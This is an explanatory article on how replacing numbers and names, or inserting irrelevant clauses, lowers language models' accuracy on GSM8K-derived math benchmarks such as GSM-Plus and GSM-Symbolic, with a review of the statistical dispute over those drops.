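# How changed values and irrelevant clauses affect mathematical reasoning in language models

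## Two ways to change a math word problem

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often measure how well these models reason by giving them arithmetic problems told as short stories. A model that answers correctly may have worked the problem out, or it may have reproduced the solution to a very similar problem in its training data. To tell these apart, researchers take a problem that a model already solves, alter it in a way that should not make it harder for a competent solver, and see whether accuracy falls.

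Researchers have mostly studied two ways to change a math word problem. The first replaces its numbers or names, and the second adds a clause that fits the story but doesn't affect the answer. Both have lowered models' accuracy, the second usually by more. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much of either drop is real.

### GSM8K and worked solutions

Most of this work starts from GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a dataset that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. OpenAI hired people to write its problems, which number about 8,500. The Hugging Face dataset card lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Solutions take two to eight steps and nearly always use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem. The designers tried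 to avoid problems that shared a template or differed only in superficial details, so that test results would indicate how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. Studies of changed problems instead create near-copies of existing ones.

Scoring usually checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. Some of the reference answers are also wrong. When OpenAI's contractors re-solved a sample of the finished problems, they still disagreed on 1.7% of them. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the test set. A flawless solver would therefore probably score a point or two below 100%, and gaps of that size between strong models mean little. Faulty problems don't explain every failure, however. After cleaning up examples from fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025)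 found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that the leading models of the time still got some elementary word problems wrong.

GSM8K was hard for models in 2021 but no longer is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks on which the best models passed 90% between 2020 and 2025. Once most models score near the maximum, the original problems do little to distinguish them, which is another reason to test changed versions.

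Models do much better on these problems when they write out their working. Cobbe's team trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to give full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called the worked steps a chain of thought. They showed that a large enough model will write one without further training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model gives 27 when asked for the answer alone, but gets 9 when it writes out the two steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the gain on GSM8K at 16% to 47% and says the method has been standard practice since.

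The written steps also give a reader some idea of where a solution went wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 incorrect solutions by LaMDA, a Google model, and judged 46% of them almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% contained serious errors of understanding or coherence. Wei and colleagues also tried prompting models to write only an equation before the answer, which helped little on GSM8K. They thought the questions were too hard to turn into an equation without first reasoning in words. An irrelevant clause can cause errors in this translation from story to equation. The written steps are only a guide because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet fully describe the computation behind a model's answer.

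### A problem as a plan plus values

One GSM8K problem is enough to define both changes. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18.

This calculation has two parts. There is a plan, the sequence of operations, and there are the values that go into it. Call the plan f and the list of values v:

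f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d

v = (16, 3, 4, 2)

f(v) = 18

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) make much the same division in *AbstRaL*. They treat each problem as an instance of an underlying abstraction, and the phrase "instantiation shifts" comes from their paper.

An **instantiation shift** keeps f and replaces v with new values v′, so the correct answer becomes f(v′). *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) changes Janet's numbers to 20, 5, 6 and 3, and the same plan now gives (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 = 27. Changing only Janet's name is also an instantiation shift, but the answer stays at 18 because no operation uses the name.

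**Distractor insertion** keeps both f and v and adds text that does not change the answer, f(v). In the GSM-Plus version, Janet also feeds two eggs to her pet parrot, but a neighbour gives her two eggs to replace them. She sells as many eggs as before and still makes $18. A solver that subtracts the parrot's eggs but overlooks the replacements gets (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14.

The parrot sentence is a slightly odd distractor, because a solver can subtract two eggs, add two back and still arrive at 18. With other distractors, using the added numbers gives a wrong answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) call the distractors in *GSM-Symbolic* "NoOp" clauses because they require no operation.

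Neither change alters the reasoning the problem requires, but changing the values can make the arithmetic harder. GSM-Plus has a version with 1,600 eggs, of which 400 go into muffins, and the answer is $2,394. In another version, Janet eats a quarter of an egg and sells the rest at $2.50 each, which comes to $29.375. Both fit the definition of an instantiation shift. A model that fails them may have the right plan but make an arithmetic error, so the choice of new values matters.

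### Clauses that do change the answer

Some studies also add clauses that belong in the calculation, and it is easy to confuse the results with those for distractors. GSM-Plus has one of these for Janet as well: she uses two eggs every day for a homemade hair mask. Nobody replaces them. The plan now needs a fifth value e,

g(a, b, c, d, e) = (a − b − c − e) × d

and the correct answer is 14.

So 14 is correct only in the hair-mask version. Both added sentences begin by taking two eggs away, and the solver has to read on to find out whether the loss is undone. A solver that always ignored the added sentence would get the parrot version right but the hair-mask version wrong.

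Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthen problems in a similar way. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. They then add a third rate of $0.30 a minute from the 25-minute mark, which lowers the cost of an hour to $24, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. Each added relevant clause makes the problem harder, for people as well as models. If accuracy falls, the extra work may fully explain the drop. With a true distractor, the only extra work that could explain a drop is noticing that the clause doesn't matter.

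### Why one test cannot stand in for the other

A model could do well on changed values and badly on irrelevant clauses, or the reverse. Two hypothetical, deliberately crude solvers illustrate this.

The first has memorised stories with their answers, and it returns the answer to whichever story is most similar to the given problem. The second has memorised nothing and follows a rule: start from the first number, subtract every later number of eggs, and multiply by the price.

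| Version of the problem | Correct answer | Memorising solver | Rule-following solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Values changed to 20, 5, 6 and 3 | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Parrot sentence added | 18 | 18 | 10 |

The memorising solver fails when the numbers change. It still answers correctly when the parrot is added, because the parrot doesn't change the answer and the story is still recognisably Janet's. If it needed an exact match of the text, it would fail both tests. The rule-following solver handles any values that fit the pattern, but it fails when the parrot is added because it subtracts the neighbour's two eggs along with the parrot's two and gets (16 − 3 − 4 − 2 − 2) × 2 = 10.

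Passing one test therefore does not logically imply passing or failing the other. A large drop in accuracy when distractors are added is also poor evidence of memorised answers, since a solver that had memorised the answers could still get those problems right. Real models do not fit either type exactly, and one model may combine some recall with some overused rules.

### Distribution shift

Both changes are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the problems a model learned from and the problems it faces in the test. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, put a number on the difference. Take any set of problems, and compare how probable it is under the training distribution with how probable it is under the test distribution. The largest gap that any set can produce is the total variation distance, written Δ, which runs from 0 (identical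 distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here "error" means average loss, B is the largest possible loss on a single problem, and n is the number of training examples. The middle term grows with the shift, and the last term shrinks as n increases.

This is an upper bound on the error, and a model's actual error may be far lower. The bound is also less useful for Janet's ducks than it looks. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, the largest possible loss, so the bound no longer rules anything out. If a test consists entirely of texts that hardly ever occur in training, Δ is close to 1, whether the texts are new because of their numbers or because of an added clause about a parrot. We can't use the formula to predict which change should hurt more until someone decides which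 differences between texts matter.

Zhao's group also trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations, one that moves each letter along the alphabet and one that rotates the order of the string. On combinations of operations they had seen in training, the models got the full chain of steps and the answer right 100% of the time. On a new combination of the same two operations, they got 0.01%. This test changed the sequence of operations. In the terms used for Janet, that is a change of plan, which neither new values nor a distractor involves.

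Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that distractors mislead models because the problems they were trained on contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number in a problem would have worked throughout training but would fail once a problem included an irrelevant number. Changing only the values would not reveal this habit, because it works for any values. Changed values are better suited to detecting data contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. Contamination can raise the score on the original problems without helping much with the changed versions.

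### Two measures of a drop

Researchers report the drop in accuracy in two ways. Let A be a model's accuracy on the original problems and A′ its accuracy on the changed ones.

Percentage-point drop = A − A′

Relative drop = (A − A′) / A

The first divides the net loss by the total number of problems in the test. The second divides it by the number of problems the model solved before the change. GSM-Plus uses the second and calls it the performance drop rate.

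Drops in percentage points and drops relative to original accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. Averaged over the eight kinds of change in GSM-Plus, GPT-4 fell from 93.25% to 85.58%, and LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 13.42% to 8.12%. GPT-4 lost more points (7.7 against 5.3), but LLaMA-2-7B lost a larger share of its original accuracy (39.5% against 8.2%). Percentage points make weak models look robust because a model that starts at 13% has only 13 points to lose.

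Papers don't always specify whether a drop in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. The best-known figure in this literature, the drop of "up to 65%" in the abstract of *GSM-Symbolic*, matches a loss in percentage points, since Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 83.7% on GSM8K and 18.0% with NoOp clauses. The relative drop is about 78%. The figure also depends on the baseline. Phi-3-mini scored 80.7% on problems with new names and numbers but no added clause, and the loss from that score is 62.7 points. Gao's group, by contrast, reports relative drops for the same family of problems.

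Both measures are also net figures, because a model sometimes fails the original problem but solves the changed version. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved both versions in 81.54% of pairs. Subtracting this from its accuracy on each version shows that GPT-4 solved only the original in 11.7% of pairs and only the changed version in 4.0%. The 7.7-point drop is the difference between these two percentages.

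## Benchmarks that apply both changes to the same problems

Two benchmarks from 2024, GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic, apply both changes, new values and irrelevant clauses, to the same seed problems. Each tests the same models on both kinds of altered problem, so the drops in accuracy can be compared directly. On both benchmarks, irrelevant clauses lowered most models' accuracy far more than new values did. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small open models.

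### Eight versions of every problem

Li and colleagues made eight versions of each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, for a total of 10,552. Five of the eight kinds of change appeared earlier in the examples with Janet's ducks: new numbers of the same length, numbers with more digits, decimals or fractions in place of whole numbers, a distractor, and an added relevant clause. The sixth only rewords the problem. The seventh reverses it, so that the solver is given Janet's income and has to work out the price of an egg. The eighth deletes a fact that the solver needs, such as the number of eggs, and the right response is to point out that the question has no answer.

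GPT-4 wrote the first draft of every version, with instructions to edit as little as possible. Some drafts were unusable, for example because a distractor changed the answer or the problem was too hard for grade school. Human annotators revised 18.85% of the drafts. They accepted 97% of the reworded problems, 92% of those with new numbers of the same length, and 88% of those with distractors, but only 30% of the reversed ones.

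The check probably missed some faulty distractors. At least three annotators judged each of 1,000 versions, and they agreed about 90% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was only 0.567. Faulty distractors can't be very common, though, because three annotators who worked through 50 seed problems and all their versions scored 96.8% on the originals and 98.8% on the changed ones. According to the benchmark's web page, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating the Robustness of LLMs*, they got every distractor problem right.

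### What each change cost

The same web page lists the accuracy of 24 of the 25 models on each kind of change. Averaging their drops gives this ranking:

| Change to the problem | Mean drop (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Rewording | 0.4 |
| Numbers with more digits | 4.7 |
| New numbers of the same length | 5.5 |
| Decimals or fractions | 13.3 |
| Distractor | 21.4 |
| Question reversed | 21.6 |
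| Relevant clause added | 27.6 |
| Needed fact deleted | 54.3 |

Adding a distractor lowered accuracy about four times as much as replacing numbers with others of the same length. It lowered accuracy about as much as reversing the question, even though only the reversed question needs a new plan. Rewording barely lowered accuracy, so these models were not simply recognising the exact text of GSM8K problems. Longer numbers lowered accuracy no more than new numbers of the same length, possibly because some were round, like Janet's 1,600 eggs and the 400 she bakes into muffins, and so easy to calculate with.

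Converting a number to a decimal or fraction should be an instantiation shift, but some of the conversions changed more than the values. In one seed problem, Betsy and Donovan make a meal in 98 minutes, and Betsy's part takes 18 minutes longer than Donovan's. In the changed version, the meal takes 9.8 hours and Betsy's part takes "1.8 times longer". The solver now has to multiply instead of add, which changes the plan. So the 13-point drop partly reflects problems that are not instantiation shifts.

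Other conversions kept the same solution plan but still caused errors unrelated to difficult arithmetic. In another problem, Paul has 80 marbles and loses a quarter of them. When the text gave the loss as 0.25 of his marbles instead of 1/4, the model SEGO-13B subtracted 0.25 from 80.

GPT-4 was the only one of the 24 models whose score fell less with distractors (2.5 points) than with new numbers of the same length (3.5 points), a difference of about 13 problems. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage on distractors that it had drafted itself. Li and colleagues checked for this kind of bias across all eight changes. GPT-4 scored 87.4% on its own drafts and 85.6% on the corrected set, which they took as a sign that any bias was minimal. This is a weak test because about four-fifths of the problems are the same in both sets.

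### Models that write programs

Some of the 25 models answer by writing a short program. A computer runs it and does the arithmetic, but the model still has to decide which numbers to use and what to do with them. If new values mainly cause calculation errors and distractors mainly cause bad plans, writing programs should help with new values but not with distractors.

Li and colleagues compare MAmmoTH-Coder-13B, which writes programs, with Abel-13B, which writes its reasoning in words. Averaged over the three numerical changes, the relative drop was 11.8% for MAmmoTH-Coder-13B and 14.0% for Abel-13B. For "non-numerical variations", which include distractors and other changes, the drops were 23.2% and 16.1%. For distractors alone, the drops were larger and much closer together, at 33.4% and 31.8%.

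Five of the models with 13 billion parameters had extra training in math and write either only programs or only words. Their relative drops are as follows:

| Model | Output | Numerical changes | Distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abel-13B | Words | 14.0% | 31.8% |
| MetaMath-13B | Words | 15.8% | 39.4% |
| MAmmoTH-Coder-13B | Program | 11.8% | 33.4% |
| MAmmoTH-13B | Program | 13.4% | 40.6% |
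| SEGO-13B | Program | 11.4% | 43.9% |

All three models that write programs lost less accuracy on changed numbers than either model that reasons in words. On distractors, the two groups' losses overlapped, though the program-writing models did slightly worse on average. The models also differ in their training data, so output format may not fully explain these differences. Exact arithmetic did not prevent distractors from lowering accuracy. ToRA-7B, which combines programs with written reasoning, lost more points on distractors than any other model, falling from 67.5% to 26.0%.

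One of MAmmoTH-13B's programs shows why. Jack has $100, and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100, so he ends up with $120. The distractor adds that Sophia has just spent $30 of her remaining money on a book. MAmmoTH-13B's program starts from Jack's 100, subtracts 1/5, subtracts 30 and prints 69.8. The computer did both subtractions correctly, but neither belongs in the solution. The program should have added 20 for Sophia's gift, so removing the subtraction of 30 would not be enough to correct the answer.

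### Templates in place of single rewrites

GSM-Plus has only one version of each problem for each kind of change. To get many versions of each problem, Mirzadeh and colleagues, a team mostly at Apple, turned 100 randomly chosen problems from the GSM8K test set into templates.

In one of the seed problems, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls the tube holds (14). The template has slots for Sophie's name, the nephew and all the numbers. A program draws each of the three known toy counts from 5 to 100 and keeps only combinations in which the toys and the balls add up to the stated total. Other templates have their own conditions, commonly that a division must give a whole number.

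An automatic check confirms that no original value is left in the template and that putting the original values back gives the original answer. The team also read ten random versions from each template. After testing all the models, they rechecked every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues aimed for numbers close to those in GSM8K, but did not achieve this in Sophie's template. Its totals start at 100 and its answers at 85, so every new version has a larger total and a larger answer than the original.

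The researchers generated 50 versions from each template and arranged them into 50 test sets, each containing one version of every seed problem. Each of the 25 models therefore has 50 scores instead of one. The prompt contained eight worked examples from GSM8K, and the models wrote out a chain of thought. Nearly all of them always chose the most probable next piece of text, so random sampling did not cause the variation in their scores. The exceptions were o1-mini and o1-preview, because OpenAI did not let users control sampling for these models.

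Mirzadeh and colleagues compare each model's score on the original problems with the distribution of its scores on the 50 new sets. Gemma2-9b-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, solved 87 of the 100 original problems. It averaged 79.1% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points and a gap of more than 12 points between its best and worst sets. The gap was about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Most models did better on the originals than on the average new set, and the team suggests data contamination as one explanation. GPT-4o (95.0% on the originals, 94.9% on the new sets) and Llama3-8b-instruct (74.0% and 74.6%) scored about the same on both.

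*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found the effect of changed values significant for only 8 of 20 models and traced part of it to larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had themselves checked whether arithmetic was to blame. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. That looks like a negligible difference, but a solution needs every equation to be right. Suppose that a solution has four equations and that errors in them are independent:

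0.989⁴ ≈ 95.7%

0.983⁴ ≈ 93.4%

The gap is then 2.3 points, more than a quarter of the 7.9 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost. By this rough estimate, arithmetic explains some of the loss but not most of it.

In the team's table of results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic. Two different networks would hardly ever agree that closely. The base version of Llama3-8b scores 55.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on the changed problems, which suggests that someone copied the tuned version's result into the wrong row. The evidence on changed values therefore probably covers about 20 models, not 25.

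### Names, numbers and both together

Mirzadeh and colleagues report results for six models when only names, only numbers, or both were changed. The names include those of foods and currencies as well as people. On average, the six models solved 84.5% of the original problems, 85.8% with new names, 82.3% with new numbers and 79.3% with both.

New names alone did no harm, and five of the six models scored slightly higher with them. New numbers alone lowered accuracy by about two points. Changing both lowered it by about five points, though the separate effects add up to a drop of only about one. This difference is clearest in Phi-3-medium, which scored 89.0% on the original problems, 91.8% with new names, 89.0% with new numbers and 82.5% with both.

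The team does not explain why the combination is so much worse. A model might recognise a familiar problem by either its names or its numbers and fail to recognise it only when both are new, which would be consistent with contamination. The program may also have happened to draw harder numbers for the combined version. Either way, the loss from changing both names and numbers is small compared with the loss from adding a clause.

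### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp by extending their templates with statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, the solver has to find how many kiwis Oliver picks in total. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average".

A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both answered 185, and their chains of thought go wrong at the same step:

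1. Friday's total is 44 and Saturday's is 58, which is correct.
2. Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88, which is also correct.
3. Five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller, so the models subtract them: 88 − 5 = 83. This is the error.
4. The sum is 44 + 58 + 83 = 185, which is the right sum of the wrong numbers.

In the notation used for Janet's ducks, the correct plan is f(a, b) = a + b + 2a. The models instead carried out g(a, b, e) = a + b + (2a − e), where e is the number of small kiwis. The error is in the plan, which subtracts e when the story doesn't call for it. The models made no arithmetic mistakes and used each value from the story correctly.

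o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, made similar mistakes. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at prices that come to $291, and the question asks how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The model took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. In another, a shopper buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost. The answer is $60. A clause mentions a plan to donate three loaves and two muffins, and both o1-preview and o1-mini left the donated items out and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turned a statement into an operation in this way. For instance, they commonly treated any mention of a discount as a cue to multiply.

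### How much accuracy a NoOp clause cost

The NoOp problems also have new names and numbers, because the team built them from the GSM-Symbolic templates. A fair estimate of what the clause itself cost has to start from accuracy on those templates, not from GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested:

| Model | GSM8K | New names and numbers | New values plus two relevant clauses | New values plus one NoOp clause |
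| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Total losses for the 21 models in the team's chart range from 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview to 65.7 for Phi-3-mini. The Phi-3-mini result is the source of the headline "65%" figure.

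All six models did worse with one irrelevant clause than with two clauses that required extra steps, so extra length and extra steps can't be the main reason for the NoOp drop. On GSM-Plus, however, a relevant clause lowered scores more than a distractor did, by an average of 27.6 points compared with 21.4.

The drop in accuracy for strong models also differs greatly between the two benchmarks. GPT-4 lost 2.5 points to the distractors in GSM-Plus, while GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, lost about 32 to NoOp clauses. Differences between the clauses are a more likely explanation than GPT-4o being that much more distractible. Annotators checked the GSM-Plus distractors, and human solvers had no trouble with a sample of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe checks on their templates but no separate test of whether people would agree that each NoOp clause is irrelevant. A solver could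 reasonably read "If we plan to donate three loaves" as an instruction to leave those loaves out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that, for GPT-4o and two newer models, the drop on a recreated set of clauses nearly vanished after the ambiguous ones were removed.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A model might fail on NoOp problems only because its prompt doesn't indicate that a clause can be irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by replacing the prompt's eight worked examples from GSM8K with more helpful ones.

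In the NoOp-Symb test, all eight examples were versions of the problem the model had to solve, with different values and no NoOp clause. Each example showed the correct plan, so the model only had to apply it again. In the NoOp-NoOp test, the eight examples were other problems, each with a NoOp clause that the solution ignored.

The table shows accuracy on NoOp problems, in percent, with each set of examples:

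| Model | GSM8K examples | Same problem without the clause (NoOp-Symb) | Other problems with NoOp clauses (NoOp-NoOp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium | 29.4 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemma2b | 4.7 | 48.3 | 3.1 |

Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8b-instruct barely improved when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise this kind of result in their introduction and conclusion, and infer a deep flaw that examples in the prompt can't easily repair. But the two weaker models, Mistral-7b-v0.1 and Gemma2b, improved enormously. With the solved versions in the prompt, they did better on NoOp problems than they normally did on plain GSM8K, where they scored 44.5% and 12.1%. The paper calls this "a very notable observation" but doesn't explain it.

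Mistral-7b-v0.1 and Gemma2b may have copied the solution plan from the examples and filled in the new values. Both are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and tend to continue whatever pattern is in the prompt. A copied plan doesn't use the extra clause, so it leads to the right answer. Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8b-instruct, which have been trained to follow instructions, may have solved each problem from scratch and been misled by the clause again. Four models are too few to establish this. If this explanation is right, the weaker models succeeded by imitating a pattern, which seems at odds with the idea that pattern matching makes NoOp clauses so damaging.

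The examples with ignored clauses helped none of the four models, which is some evidence against the view that models use the clause only because they suppose the questioner wants them to. A model that left out the small kiwis for that reason could have learned from eight examples to ignore such remarks. But these four models may have been too weak to learn a general lesson from examples about other subjects. The team reports no such test for GPT-4o or o1-preview, which would have been better able to learn it.

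### The pattern-matching hypothesis

Mirzadeh and colleagues propose that language models solve a problem by comparing it with similar ones from their training data and reproducing the steps used to solve those, rather than by reasoning formally. They distinguish this from rote memorisation, since a model may match fairly abstract patterns of reasoning as well as particular words.

The hypothesis would explain several of their results. If a model's success depends on how closely a problem resembles its training data, its accuracy should vary between versions that need identical steps, as it did. Adding relevant clauses should also lower accuracy, by making a close match harder to find. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one such clause and to 41.8% with two, so the second clause lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as the first. The hypothesis would also explain the kiwi error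 if training on problems without irrelevant numbers has taught models to use every number in a problem.

The NoOp errors are stronger evidence than the variation in scores or the lower scores on longer problems. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will score differently from one set of 100 problems to the next, and longer problems give it more chances to make them. But random mistakes would not lead two models from different companies to make the same unnecessary subtraction. These errors seem to come from a solver that overuses a rule, such as "subtract whatever the story sets apart", rather than one that has memorised the answers.

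Rewording a problem barely lowered accuracy on GSM-Plus, and changing the names did not lower it on GSM-Symbolic. So if pattern matching explains the failures, the models must be matching story structure and typical operations rather than wording. Pattern matching of that kind is hard to distinguish from imperfect reasoning. A pupil who has learned that "but five of them" usually signals a subtraction might make the same mistake with the kiwis.

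### What changes along with the clause

The kiwi clause makes the problem longer, adds a number, applies that number to objects the solver has to count, and begins with "but", as if it were a correction. Any of these features could cause the subtraction, and a researcher would have to vary them separately to find out which one does. For example, the clause could be replaced with "Some of them were a bit smaller than average", which has no number to subtract, or with "Oliver's sister is five", which has a number that doesn't refer to kiwis. GSM-NoOp has no matched sets of clauses like these, and GSM-Plus has only one distractor per problem.

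Changing the values raises a similar difficulty, since a score based on the final answer doesn't separate remembered answers from arithmetic errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they neither scored the solution steps nor investigated why models failed.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also objects that such studies apply a change at a single intensity and report a single drop in performance. Its tests use the same 100 seed problems as GSM-Symbolic but increase the amount of distracting context in stages, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed.

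## Statistical re-analysis of changed numbers and names

On GSM-Symbolic, changing the names and numbers in a problem usually lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points. Each model's score on the original problems is based on only 100 answers, so one answer changes it by a percentage point. Critics have therefore asked how much of the drop comes from the new values and how much from chance or harder arithmetic.

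### Fifty versions of one template

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 changed problems, but they come from only 100 templates. A model that uses the wrong method to count Sophie's toys will probably fail most of the 50 versions of that problem, so the later failures add little information. If a model always solved either every version of a template or none, 5,000 answers would carry no more information than 100, one from each template.

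Real models partly approach this extreme. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 open models on the same problems. Gemma-2-27b-it got either every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 templates, while gemma-7b did so for 10.

A test that treats the 5,000 answers as independent can therefore overstate the evidence. The 100 original answers limit the evidence even more. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard method gives error bars that are too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred problems.

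### The dispute over the right test

A difference is statistically significant, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of a model's 50 new scores with its score on the originals. For Gemma2-9b-it, with 87 on the originals and an average of 79.1 (standard deviation 3.0) on the new sets:

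standard error = 3.0 / √50 ≈ 0.42

t = (87 − 79.1) / 0.42 ≈ 19

A value beyond about 2 counts as significant. By this test, every model examined except Llama3-8B and GPT-4o did significantly worse on the new versions.

The test wrongly treats 87 as a fixed quantity, when it is the score on one particular set of values. Most of the new sets would also differ significantly from the average by this test, because it counts any difference of more than about 0.85 points as significant. With a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly three in four sets differ from the average by more than that.

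Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) raised this kind of objection in a blog post, which they later revised as ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They model each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, with one probability of success per model. They then use Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in the original score as well as the new ones. If Gemma2-9b-it's true success rate is 79.1%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of

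√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points

and the gap of 7.9 points is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

Under this test, 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, 1 did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results are doubtful, because Gemma-7b (worse) and Llama3-8b (better) are among the base models whose scores were probably miscopied. In the 2026 rerun, gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, and Llama-3-8B did worse on the new versions. Without these two results, the only significant differences are the lower scores of Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 on the new versions.

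Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models as a group did worse when the values changed. Related models tend to succeed and fail together, so the test used seven that were reasonably independent. With the largest model from each family, p was 0.047, and with the smallest, 0.078 (p is the probability of a difference at least this large if changing the values has no effect). They call this weak evidence of a decline. The same methods gave much stronger evidence that irrelevant clauses reduce performance. All 25 models did significantly worse with these "NoOp" clauses, and p was 0.016 for both groups of seven, the lowest value the test can give with seven models.

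Fisher's test is probably too conservative for changed values, because it doesn't account for the templates that the original and new problems share. A model's scores vary less when every set uses the same 100 templates. Gemma2-9b-it's standard deviation across the 50 sets was 3.0 points, compared with the 4.1 expected if every answer were independent and equally likely to be correct. If we treat the original problems as a 51st set, the model's score of 87 on them is 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which would be significant. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that their error bars were too wide for this reason, but they lacked the answers to individual questions that a better test requires.

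In the revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own more clearly. But they reject the coin-toss model. A pupil who can do grade-school problems but not high-school ones will score exactly ten every time on a test with ten of each, not just ten on average. Similarly, they argue, someone who truly understands a problem should solve it again whenever only the names change, and someone who fails it should fail again, but Gemma2-9b did not behave like this.

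A model that solves a problem with one set of names and fails it with another is inconsistent, and arithmetic slips don't explain the difference when the numbers stay the same. But inconsistency doesn't imply lower average accuracy, and new names alone did not lower the average on GSM-Symbolic. A comparison of matched problems is still needed to show whether new values make models less accurate on average or just inconsistent.

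### A comparison that allows for the template

Długosz's team had the answers to individual questions, because they ran the models themselves. They fitted a generalised linear mixed model, separately for each language model:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

In full, this is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of one. Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a changed version. The term u varies by template to account for differences in difficulty. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of changing the values when difficulty is held constant, and e^β₁ is the corresponding odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that changing the values halves the odds of a correct answer on a given template.

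The team used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in β₁. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, kept each template's original problem and all its versions together, and refitted the model. They did this 2,000 times. If β₁ is negative in nearly every refit, the result doesn't depend on a few unusual templates. The p-value is twice the share of refits in which β₁ has the less common sign.

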